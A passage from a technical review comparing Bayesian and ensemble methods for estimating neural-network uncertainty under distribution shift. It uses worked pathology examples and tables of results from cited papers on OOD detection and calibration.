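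Their recommended default still treats only the last layer as uncertain. When they applied the method to an already trained network, the last-layer version usually performed better than the version covering all the weights, which tended to underfit. The last-layer version also needed almost no more time or memory than a MAP network.

Someone still has to choose the prior variance. Daxberger and colleagues favour the value that makes the training data most probable under the model, because this needs no separate validation data. Blundell and colleagues had found that adjusting the prior during variational training made results worse. In the test case, doubling the prior variance raises the exact variance on the new hospital's slides from 2 to 4 but barely changes it on familiar slides. The training data therefore provide little direct guidance on the value that matters most for the shift.

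SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also fits a bell curve around one solution, but it estimates the width from how the weights vary during training. The developer continues training after the network reaches a good solution, records the weights at intervals, and computes their average and covariance. SWAG simplifies the covariance to a diagonal part plus a few directions in which the weights moved together.

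Daxberger and colleagues point out that SWAG requires storing many copies of the network and, for networks with batch normalisation, recomputing the statistics that rescale each layer's inputs. In their tests, SWAG took almost twice as long to train as a MAP network, and prediction took more than ten times as long with the 30 samples SWAG's inventors recommend.

The training path shows uncertainty only in directions in which the weights keep moving. In the test case, each training slide changes both weights by the same amount, so random variation between slides changes their sum but never their difference. Once training has settled, SWAG gives a variance of zero on the new hospital's slides. Training a deep network is far less regular, but the example shows why the movement of the weights is an unreliable measure of what the data leave undetermined.

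### Distance from the data in a single pass

Another weakness of a posterior over the last layer is that its uncertainty depends on the input only through the features computed by the earlier layers. A network trained to separate breast metastasis from normal tissue can discard everything irrelevant to that distinction. It may then compute almost the same features for a lymphoma slide as for a slide of normal tissue, a problem known as feature collapse. The prediction for the lymphoma slide would then be about as confident as the prediction for the normal one.

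SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) estimate uncertainty with one network and one forward pass. Both constrain the earlier layers so that different inputs keep different features, then put a Gaussian process on top so that uncertainty rises with distance from the training features.

The constraint suits residual networks, in which each block adds a correction *g*(*h*) to its input *h*. Spectral normalisation limits the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the correction can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor *c* below 1, then a distance *d* between the inputs becomes a distance *d*′ between the outputs, with

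$$(1-c)\,d \;\le\; d' \;\le\; (1+c)\,d$$

The lower limit prevents a block from mapping two different inputs to the same point. But the limits multiply from block to block, so the network can still compress distances a great deal. With *c* = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance of 1 could shrink to 0.001 or grow to 58.

Suppose we apply an RBF Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1 to the test case. The posterior variance is 0.09 at the training features and 0.98 at the new hospital's features, which are 2 away. If the earlier layers had squeezed that distance to 0.1, the posterior variance there would be only 0.10.

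An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation on large datasets. SNGP approximates it with a fixed number of random features and a Laplace approximation over the final weights. DUE summarises the training data with a small set of learned reference points and fits the Gaussian process by variational inference. Each method needs roughly one training run, plus some extra computation to enforce the constraint.

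The theory is about preserving distances between inputs, but for images these distances can be misleading. Moving a photograph a few pixels sideways may change the pixel values more than replacing its subject with a similar object. SNGP and DUE therefore depend on training to turn pixel distance into a useful measure of how unfamiliar an image is.

### Several networks from different starts

The members of a deep ensemble make different predictions because they start from different random weights and usually also see the training examples in a different order. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), ensembles are widely regarded as the state of the art in practice for uncertainty estimation. They need no special loss function and no more tuning than a single network. Training compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of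 members, and each prediction requires a pass through every member. The members can train in parallel because none depends on another.

In the test case, an ensemble's warning depends on whether its members are trained with weight decay. The training slides never change the difference between the two weights, so a member trained without weight decay keeps the difference it started with. The random start then acts as an unstated prior on whatever the data leave undetermined. If the starting weights have a variance of 1, the members disagree on the new hospital's slides with a variance of 2, the same as the exact posterior. With weight decay, if the developer trains until the weights stop changing, every member reaches the same solution and the disagreement is zero.

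The example puts ensembles at a disadvantage because its loss has a single minimum. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and training from different starting points usually leads to different ones, even with weight decay. Wilson and Izmailov accept that an ensemble is often a poor approximation when the posterior has only one peak, but reply that posteriors in deep learning have more than one.

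### The expensive reference

HMC simulates a particle sliding over a surface whose shape comes from the posterior. Each simulation gives the particle a random push and follows it through many small steps to a new setting of the weights, which a final check accepts or rejects. Every step requires a gradient computed from the whole training set.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU processors. For CIFAR-10, each new weight setting took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains, generated 290 settings in each and discarded the first 50. In total, this took about 61 million passes through the training data. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but in a trial the average acceptance rate fell from 72.2% at the smallest step size to 12.5% at the largest.

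Izmailov and colleagues regard HMC as impractical for most real uses and offer it as a standard for judging methods that need less compute. HMC is still an approximation, and their three chains had not fully converged to the same distribution over weights. However, about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images passed a common convergence check.

The table compares the computing resources each method needs and the variance it gives the score in the test case. The exact values are 0.10 and 2.

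| Method | Training | Storage | Passes per prediction | Variance, familiar slide | Variance, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 1 run | 1 set of weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | 1 set | 1 per sample | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1 slower run | 2 sets | 1 per sample | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Last-layer Laplace, full Hessian | 1 run plus the Hessian | 1 set plus a matrix | 1 | 0.10 | 2 |
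| SWAG | 1 longer run | Several sets | 1 per sample | Depends on step size | 0 |
| SNGP and DUE | 1 constrained run | 1 set plus a Gaussian process layer | 1 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Ensemble of *M* networks | *M* runs | *M* sets | *M* | 0 | 0 with weight decay, 2 without |
| HMC | Tens of thousands of epochs per sample | 1 set per sample | 1 per sample | 0.10 | 2 |

Laplace looks best in this test case partly because the posterior has one peak and the two features already distinguish the new slides from the old.

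### Whether a deep ensemble is a Bayesian method

Researchers first presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to variational inference, and their predictions were usually more accurate and better calibrated. Many people concluded that Bayesian methods did not work well in deep learning. Wilson and Izmailov conclude the opposite, because they think ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than the methods that are called Bayesian.

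They note that developers can typically use only 10 to 100 settings of the weights to estimate this average. With so few, separate training runs might be better than even exact draws from the posterior, since some of those draws could be redundant.

Other researchers object that an ensemble is only an average of MAP solutions. Wilson and Izmailov agree that it is, but argue that MAP solutions from several peaks can approximate the Bayesian average better than many samples from around one peak. They also answer the complaint that ensembles have no prior by pointing out that weight decay is one. An ensemble does not converge to the true posterior as members are added, but neither does a Laplace approximation as samples are added, nor does nearly any variational method.

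Tom Minka raises a subtler objection in a note that distinguishes Bayesian averaging from model combination. Some ensembles combine simple models into a richer one that no member could match. A Bayesian average reflects only uncertainty about which single model is right, and that uncertainty disappears as data accumulate. Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles behave like Bayesian averages, since their members converge as the posterior does.

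Wilson and Izmailov's answer about weighting is less convincing. An ensemble weights its members equally, whereas a Bayesian average should weight each peak of the posterior by its total probability. They expect these weights to be nearly equal, because the solutions have similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each. But the probability of a peak depends on its volume as well as its height, and small differences in width compound across many dimensions. If two peaks are equally high and one is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions, it holds about 21,000 times as much probability. Equal weights may still give good predictions even though they do not follow from the posterior.

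To measure how closely methods that need less compute match HMC, Izmailov and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method and counted how often each method's most probable class was the same as HMC's. One of these methods, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is a sampler that adds random noise to ordinary training steps.

| Method compared with HMC | Same class, CIFAR-10 | Same class, CIFAR-10-C |
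|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 72.0% |

The ensemble was clearly closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference was, which supports Wilson and Izmailov on that comparison. Whether it was closer than SGLD depends on the measure. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat SGLD on undamaged images in total variation, which compares the full set of predicted probabilities. But in the values they report, SGLD is closer to HMC, at 0.110 compared with 0.115 for the ensemble.

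The experiment did not include the Laplace approximation, so it does not directly support the claim that ensembles are more Bayesian than Laplace. Daxberger and colleagues doubt that covering a single peak of the posterior is as limiting in practice as it sounds. The ensemble's predictions also differed from HMC's on about a fifth of the damaged images, although even separate HMC chains differed from each other on 14% of them. An ensemble approximates the Bayesian average reasonably well on familiar images, but much less closely under covariate shift.

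### Whether one larger network would do

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether the benefits of an ensemble come from having several models at all. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as *U* = 1 − Σ*p*², where the sum runs over the class probabilities, and split the ensemble's uncertainty in two:

$$\underbrace{U(\bar{f})}_{\text{ensemble}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[f]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U(f)]}_{\text{average within networks}}$$

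If two networks give tumour probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, each has an uncertainty of 0.095, while their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5. The difference of 0.405 comes from the disagreement between the networks. As with entropy, practitioners often interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average of the networks' individual uncertainties as aleatoric uncertainty.

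Abe and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The shifted test sets contained newly collected photographs, photographs from a different source, or artificially damaged ones. The networks in each ensemble disagreed more on the shifted images, as advocates of ensembles would expect.

The researchers then compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The extra disagreement on shifted images almost vanished, leaving a difference that was either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen on the shifted images because each network had become less certain by itself, so it added little as a separate sign of shift.

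Abe and colleagues worked out an example in which exact Bayesian inference passed the same check. Its variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after they controlled for observation noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior and advise caution in using an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They take no position on whether an ensemble counts as an approximate Bayesian average.

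The next experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. The measure was the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of the test set. They also improved on a single small network for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

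This pattern matters because an ensemble's disagreement on an image equals its improvement in Brier score over its average member. In the two-network example, if the patch contains tumour, the members' average score is 0.905 and the ensemble's is 0.5. The difference is 0.405, the same as the networks' disagreement. Disagreement is therefore also a good indicator of where a larger network would do better.

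To test robustness, Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data for many single networks. The networks fell close to a line, and ensembles fell along nearly the same line. An ensemble predicts better than its members on shifted images, but by about the amount expected from its better score on familiar images. The results were similar when they used the Brier score or negative log-likelihood instead of accuracy, and when they tested ensembles of different architectures or Monte Carlo dropout.

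Making an ensemble's members more varied may not help. Abe et al. (2022), in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity*, found that encouraging disagreement during training almost always produced worse ensembles, because the individual networks lost too much accuracy. They recommend combining more accurate networks even if they agree more often.

Ensembles still have a practical advantage. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas adding members reliably improves an existing design. The larger single network may also need about as many weights as the whole ensemble, so it does not necessarily save memory. The choice depends mainly on the compute available for training and prediction.

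### Evidence that could decide between the views

If the stricter Bayesian view is right, methods closer to the true posterior average should perform better on shifted data when the prior and architecture stay the same. On the pragmatic view, closeness to the posterior has no value in itself, and a method that needs less computation is preferable if its predictions are equally useful. HMC allows a direct comparison, at least for small networks. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on undamaged CIFAR-10 images (89.6% versus 88.5%) but less accurate on damaged ones.

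A Bayesian can attribute the reversal to a bad prior, so a fair test would repeat the comparison with priors designed for the expected shift. If HMC then regained its lead, researchers would have good reason to develop methods that follow the posterior more closely than ensembles do, with less computation than HMC. If ensembles still did as well as HMC under every plausible prior, a closer approximation to the posterior would be hard to justify.

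Abe and colleagues' test of disagreement also needs to be repeated with classes absent from training, because the shifted images in their main experiments all belonged to the training classes. If the members of an ensemble trained on breast tissue disagreed more about a lymphoma slide than about an equally ambiguous breast tissue slide, the ensemble would have a clear advantage over one large network.

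## The case that Bayesian inference promises nothing far from the data

A close approximation to the posterior can warn of an unfamiliar input only if the posterior itself is uncertain there. Sceptics argue that Bayes' rule gives no such guarantee. For two candidate functions *g* and *h*, the rule gives

$$\frac{p(h \mid D)}{p(g \mid D)} = \frac{p(h)}{p(g)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid h(x_i))}{p(y_i \mid g(x_i))}$$

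The likelihood includes terms only for the training inputs. The posterior's predictions far from the data therefore depend on which functions the prior allows and how it relates their values near the data to their values elsewhere.

Few developers choose a prior over weights with inputs far from the training data in mind. They generally use whatever prior is convenient because it is, as *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, "fiendishly difficult" to find weight priors that lead to sensible predictions.

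D'Angelo and Henning (2021) make the most direct case against relying on the posterior for OOD detection in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They note that researchers often test new approximations to the posterior by how well they detect OOD inputs, which gives the false impression that the exact posterior would detect them well. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would detect OOD inputs, a good score does not show that an approximation is close to it.

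### Two functions that differ everywhere

D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model class with only two functions, *g* and *h*, that differ at every input. The training data come from *g* and cover a limited range. Once the data rule out *h*, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, inside or outside that range.

Suppose *h* is greater than *g* by 1 everywhere, the two start out equally probable, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An observation with noise ε changes the log-odds of *h* against *g* by ε − 1/2. The noise averages zero, so the expected log-odds after 20 observations are −10, and the typical odds are e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. About 1.3% of datasets would still make *h* more probable than *g*.

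| Observations | Typical odds of *h* | Standard deviation of the function at any input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |

The last column is the epistemic uncertainty, and it is the same at the training inputs as a million units away.

D'Angelo and Henning point out that the true relation may exist only for the kinds of input that the task produces. A digit classifier will accept a photograph of a shoe, for which there is no correct digit. Certainty about such an input is not justified by *g* being the true function for the task's inputs, and the inference may provide no warning even if it is flawless given its assumptions.

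Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but whether the functions that fit the data still differ elsewhere depends on the prior probability of each.

### The prior of a very wide network

A network with random weights is a random function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. For infinitely wide networks, we can describe that prior exactly. Each unit adds up contributions from every unit in the previous layer. If the weights are independent and their variance is inversely proportional to that layer's width, this sum approaches a normal distribution as the width grows, by the central limit theorem. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process in this limit, and later researchers extended the result to deeper networks.

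The activation function, such as ReLU, determines the kernel of that Gaussian process. Researchers can then compute the posterior for regression exactly, so errors of approximation cannot explain its behaviour. Its variance at a new input *x*\* has the form

$$\mathrm{Var}(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x^*)\, k(x^*, x_i)$$

where the coefficients β depend on the training inputs and on *x*\*. With the RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere and the sum is large only near training inputs. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures how common an input is by placing a small bump on each observed example. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which is what an OOD detector needs.

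The ReLU kernel lacks both properties. Its values do not reliably follow the distance between inputs, and its prior variance depends on the input's size. For a network with one hidden layer, a single input, and weight and bias variances of 1, the prior variance is

$$k(x, x) = 1 + \frac{1 + x^2}{2}$$

Suppose we observe the function once, at *x* = 10, with noise variance 4. The table compares this kernel with an RBF kernel of length scale 1.

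| Input | ReLU, before | ReLU, after | RBF, before | RBF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (observed) | 51.5 | 3.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0 (never observed) | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU model is more certain at 0, where it has no data, than at its training input, 10. A detector that flags high variance would therefore flag the training input. The observation's noise and distance from zero exaggerate the problem, and a precise measurement at 10 would make the model more certain there than at 0. But the example shows that low uncertainty under this kernel can come from the prior alone.

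The results of Kristiadi and colleagues on confidence at extreme distances rely on the same growth in variance. But this growth depends on distance from the origin, so it does not ensure high uncertainty in a gap between groups of training inputs.

Other activation functions give better-behaved kernels. D'Angelo and Henning show that cosine units and units that respond only near a chosen centre both produce kernels close to the RBF kernel, although with the second kind the network's uncertainty fades far from the origin.

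### Sampling from small networks

Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning also used HMC to sample from the posteriors of small ones. One dataset had 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. Even at moderate widths, each network's uncertainty looked much like that of its infinite-width counterpart. When they treated the same data as a classification problem, the samples from a ReLU network's posterior agreed with one another even in regions with no training points.

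Another dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings, so a good detector should show high uncertainty in the centre and between the rings. The RBF kernel and the corresponding network did, but the ReLU network did not.

HMC approximates the posterior closely on problems this small, so approximation error is unlikely to explain these results. But the networks have only two inputs, so the results are weak evidence about image classifiers.

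The prior over weights also mattered when the architecture stayed the same. D'Angelo and Henning gave one network two priors, one whose weight variance shrank as layers got wider and one without this adjustment. Both versions fitted the training data well, but their uncertainty away from it was very different. A developer could not have chosen between them by looking at the fit.

Results on images complicate the argument. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two handwritten digits from 1,000 examples, then tested whether their uncertainty could identify other digits and pictures of clothing. The ReLU kernel, which has no theoretical justification for OOD detection, had an AUROC of 0.884 on the other digits and 0.995 on the clothing. The RBF kernel, which does have one, did about as well, with best results of 0.892 and 0.990.

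D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's weakness to pixel distance, a poor measure of similarity between images. Some ordinary test digits fell outside the region of low uncertainty when the length scale was short, and some unfamiliar images fell inside it when the length scale was long. The experiment supports their claim that the posterior offers no guarantee, but it does not show that RBF-like networks would solve the problem or that a ReLU network must be bad at detecting unfamiliar images.

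### Generalising well and staying uncertain

A prior that helps a model generalise may also remove the uncertainty needed to flag inputs far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning demonstrate this by fitting two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy observations of a sine wave. One has an RBF kernel and the other has a periodic kernel, which builds in the knowledge that the function repeats.

The periodic model had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF model, though these errors varied considerably between runs. The training data were also more probable under the periodic prior, typically by a factor of about 58. The periodic model's uncertainty stayed low outside the training range.

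This is because the kernel determines how uncertainty varies across inputs. With a periodic kernel, uncertainty depends on position within the cycle rather than distance from the data. For example, with prior variance 1 and one observation with noise variance 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at the observed input and also exactly one period or a thousand periods away. Half a period away, with a length scale of 1, it is 0.98.

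D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and high OOD uncertainty can conflict. Generalisation benefits from a prior restricted to functions that suit the task, whereas high uncertainty far from the training data requires a wide variety of functions that fit that data.

The severity of the conflict depends on how far the developer's knowledge extends. If the function does repeat forever, the periodic model's certainty is justified, and its predictions on shifted inputs will be correct. If the developer knows only that the function repeats within the observed range, the prior assumes more than the developer knows. A more suitable prior would be periodic inside that range and less restrictive outside it, but the developer would have to specify where the range ends. Some researchers instead use the training inputs to build priors for an expected shift.

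### When every available model is wrong

D'Angelo and Henning assume that the model class contains a correct description of the data. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, examines the case where it does not. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the single model closest to the truth, even if a mixture of several wrong models would predict better.

Suppose a certain kind of blurred patch contains tumour half the time, but the only two models available give tumour a probability of 0.3 and 0.8. Their expected negative log-likelihoods are 0.780 and 0.916, so the first fits better on average. If the models start with equal probability, the typical odds on the second after 100 patches are about 1 to 800,000. The posterior average then predicts 0.3 with almost no epistemic uncertainty. A fixed mixture with 60% of its weight on the first model and 40% on the second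 would predict the correct probability, 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.693.

The reason is a gap between two kinds of loss:

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[-\log p(y \mid x, w)\big]$$

The user cares about the loss of the averaged prediction. With enough data, the posterior minimises a different quantity, the average loss of the individual models, and a single model is always enough to do that. Masegosa proves that this also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction only when no mixture predicts better than the best single model.

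Masegosa proposes a training objective that rewards disagreement between models. In tests on images of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, it generally improved the negative log-likelihood, except that the variational versions did no better than the MAP solution at classifying CIFAR-10. This remedy is less well established than the theorem, because the networks tested had only 20 hidden units and Abe et al. found that encouraging disagreement almost always made deep ensembles worse.

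Masegosa's analysis assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, the posterior can also become almost certain of the model that fits best on the training inputs before anyone sees an input that would reveal that model's faults, as in the earlier straight-line example.

### Doubt that more of the same data cannot remove

In the two-function example, uncertainty disappears at inputs that nobody has observed. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs the opposite case, in which uncertainty never disappears, no matter how much training data there is.

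We can picture the construction as two hospitals. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips. At the second, every label equals a hidden value *J*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training labels do not depend on *J*, so they provide no information about it. An exact Bayesian model that includes *J* therefore keeps 1 bit of uncertainty about the second hospital's labels after any number of training examples. A single label from the second hospital removes that uncertainty.

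Under the usual formula, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because anyone who knew *J* could predict the label perfectly. But many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove, and they usually mean data from the same source. Young proves that the formula and this definition cannot both be right in general. He proposes separating uncertainty that more data of the same kind can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

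A hospital that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by labelling more of its usual slides may learn nothing about the slides that caused the uncertainty. If a fraction η of its data comes from the second source, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/η. In a related Gaussian process example, Young found that more ordinary data slightly increased the epistemic uncertainty at an outside input, from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32.

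Exact inference works as its advocates hope in the two-hospital case. Unlike in the two-function example, the competing hypotheses make the same predictions on the training inputs, so the data cannot rule out either. But the posterior remains uncertain only because the prior already includes the possibility that the second hospital differs in an unknown way.

Ensembles may stop capturing that uncertainty as they train. Young trained eight networks on a noisy version of the problem in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The best prediction without knowing *J* is 50%, so every network learned to predict 50% and their predictions converged. This result concerns networks trained across many versions of a problem, with *J* varying between versions.

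Young analyses an ensemble of linear models trained on a single dataset, where each model has more weights than there are examples. The ensemble's variance at a new input equals the exact posterior variance multiplied by (α/τ)², where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ that of the prior. In the earlier slide example with two features, raising the variance of the starting weights from 1 to 4 would raise the ensemble's variance at the new hospital from 2 to 8, even though this training setting is unrelated to the hospital and the exact posterior variance would remain 2.

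### Priors stated over functions

Some Bayesians accept that weight priors are unsuitable and propose placing priors on functions instead. In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a network to fit the labels while keeping its distribution over functions close to a chosen prior. They cannot compare the two distributions at every possible input, so they compare them at a sample of "context points". The prior is highly uncertain at these points, so training encourages the network to be uncertain there and at similar inputs.

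A better prior over functions can help when it encodes real knowledge. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, modelled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements by drifting buoys. Their network used a Gaussian process prior that reflected the physics of fluids, and its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.034 for the method of Rudner and colleagues. A Gaussian process with the same physics built in but no neural network had the lowest error of the three, at 0.013.

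Cinquin and Bamler also object that the prior in Rudner and colleagues' method still comes from a distribution over weights, so it remains hard to specify. If a Gaussian process is used as the prior instead, the usual measure of divergence between it and the network's posterior is infinite, because a network with finitely many weights can produce only a small fraction of the functions that the Gaussian process allows. Cinquin and Bamler use a modified divergence that stays finite, but they too must choose the inputs at which to compute it.

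### Shifts that nobody anticipated

D'Angelo and Henning had already noted that this choice is difficult in practice, because someone must say in advance where the desired behaviour should hold, which resembles training on OOD examples. They see no intrinsic link between Bayesian inference and OOD detection, so they do not count this as a drawback of function-space priors, but it matters to anyone who wants a warning about OOD inputs. *FSP-Laplace* (2024), which combines a function-space prior with the Laplace approximation, recommends context points that cover the inputs the model might plausibly receive in use, which is sensible when the developer can list them.

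Rudner and colleagues compared generic context points (random single-colour images) with images from a related dataset. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the related images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. For networks trained on images of clothing, they were handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives the AUROC for recognising images from datasets used for neither training nor context points.

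| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Clothing against digits | Clothing against letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.947 | 0.870 | 0.749 |
| Function-space prior, generic points | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Function-space prior, related images | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.980 | 0.892 | 0.832 |

Generic context points produced a large improvement on the clothing images, so developers do not always need to foresee the shift. But they made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 images helped there even though they look little like house numbers, so a varied enough collection can prepare a network for unfamiliar images outside that collection. A deep ensemble did equally well on CIFAR-10 without context points.

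Cinquin and Bamler found a similar dependence on the choice of points with their own method. For a network trained on clothing, OOD detection accuracy was 85.3% with random points and 99.7% with the Japanese characters. For one trained on digits, it was 92.1% with random points and 98.0% with the characters. Ordinary mean-field variational inference reached 92.8% on digits, so the function-space prior gave no advantage there when used with random points.

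A developer who selected the context points by their scores on ordinary validation data would have chosen the worse detector. On familiar clothing images, the random points gave a better log-likelihood and half the calibration error, with practically the same accuracy.

No practical set of points can cover every possible image. A grid with only ten values for each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image would contain 10^784 points. The network must therefore extend its uncertainty from the chosen points to other inputs, and the prior does not guarantee that it will. Function-space priors thus answer the sceptics' objection when the developer can describe the likely inputs. For an unknown shift, they replace an obscure assumption about weights with a more visible one about which inputs to include.

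D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating inputs about which a model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. This avoids having to select OOD datasets and test whether the model is uncertain about them. When the researchers searched for high-certainty inputs among combinations of digit images, the ones an infinitely wide ReLU network was most certain about barely looked like digits.

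## Does the uncertainty stay calibrated when the data change?

A new hospital can act on a model's confidence only if that confidence means the same thing on its own slides as on the slides the model was developed on. Suppose the hospital sends a pathologist every patch that the model classifies with less than 80% confidence. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, many errors will never reach the pathologist. Researchers have tested whether averaging over models prevents this, first on artificially altered data and later on real shifts between places, years and groups of people.

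### Artificial damage

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an influential early comparison on images, text and advertising data. They tested a single ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that treated only the last layer as uncertain. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they damaged the test photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity, producing 80 altered versions of each test set.

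The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
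| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the damage increased, but the ensemble's calibration held up best. This was hard to predict from the easier test sets. At the lower quartile for CIFAR-10, dropout had a calibration error of 2.1 points and temperature scaling 2.2, both lower than the ensemble's 3.1.

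Temperature scaling can calibrate a network on familiar data and still leave it overconfident on new data. The method divides the network's scores by a constant, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back training data. Suppose a two-class network typically gives familiar patches a score of 3, which means 95% confidence, but is right on only 88% of them. Dividing by 1.51 lowers the confidence to 88%. At a new hospital, the typical score falls to 2.5 and accuracy falls to 70%. The scaled confidence is now 84%, which is 14 points too high. The right divisor would be 2.95, but nobody can work that out without labels from the new hospital.

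An ensemble can lower its confidence on individual images without new labels, because its average prediction becomes less extreme when its members disagree. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks provided most of the benefit. To test whether size alone explained this, they also doubled the number of filters in the single networks, and found no improvement under medium or heavy image damage. Abe and colleagues matched an ensemble with one much wider network, but they tested it on newly collected photographs, not damaged ones. Doubling the filters may have been too small a change to rule out size as the explanation.

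The ranking of methods also depended on the data. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, mean-field variational inference had the worst accuracy on the original test set but by far the best Brier score under heavy alteration. It was hard to train on larger problems, and it performed poorly on Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. There the experimenters replaced category values at random to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. The ensemble's median ECE was 10.0 points, slightly worse than the single network's 9.7, while dropout had 8.5 and temperature scaling 11.3. The calibration component of the Brier score ranked the methods differently, with the ensemble ahead of the others over most of the range of randomization.

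Unfamiliar classes were harder still. In a test on bacterial DNA, the networks learned ten classes and then received a mixture of those and 60 others. Even the ensemble, which did best, was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

### Does confidence fall as far as accuracy?

The ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports a signed version, which keeps the sign of each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence. Because the bins are weighted by size, the signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so we can recover the average confidence from the paper's CIFAR-10-C results.

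| Method | Accuracy, undamaged | Confidence, undamaged | Accuracy, heaviest damage | Confidence, heaviest damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 90.6% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 96.4% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8% | 94.4% | 58.4% | 85.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 77.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 73.3% | 80.8% |
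| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 84.1% | 72.8% | 64.6% |

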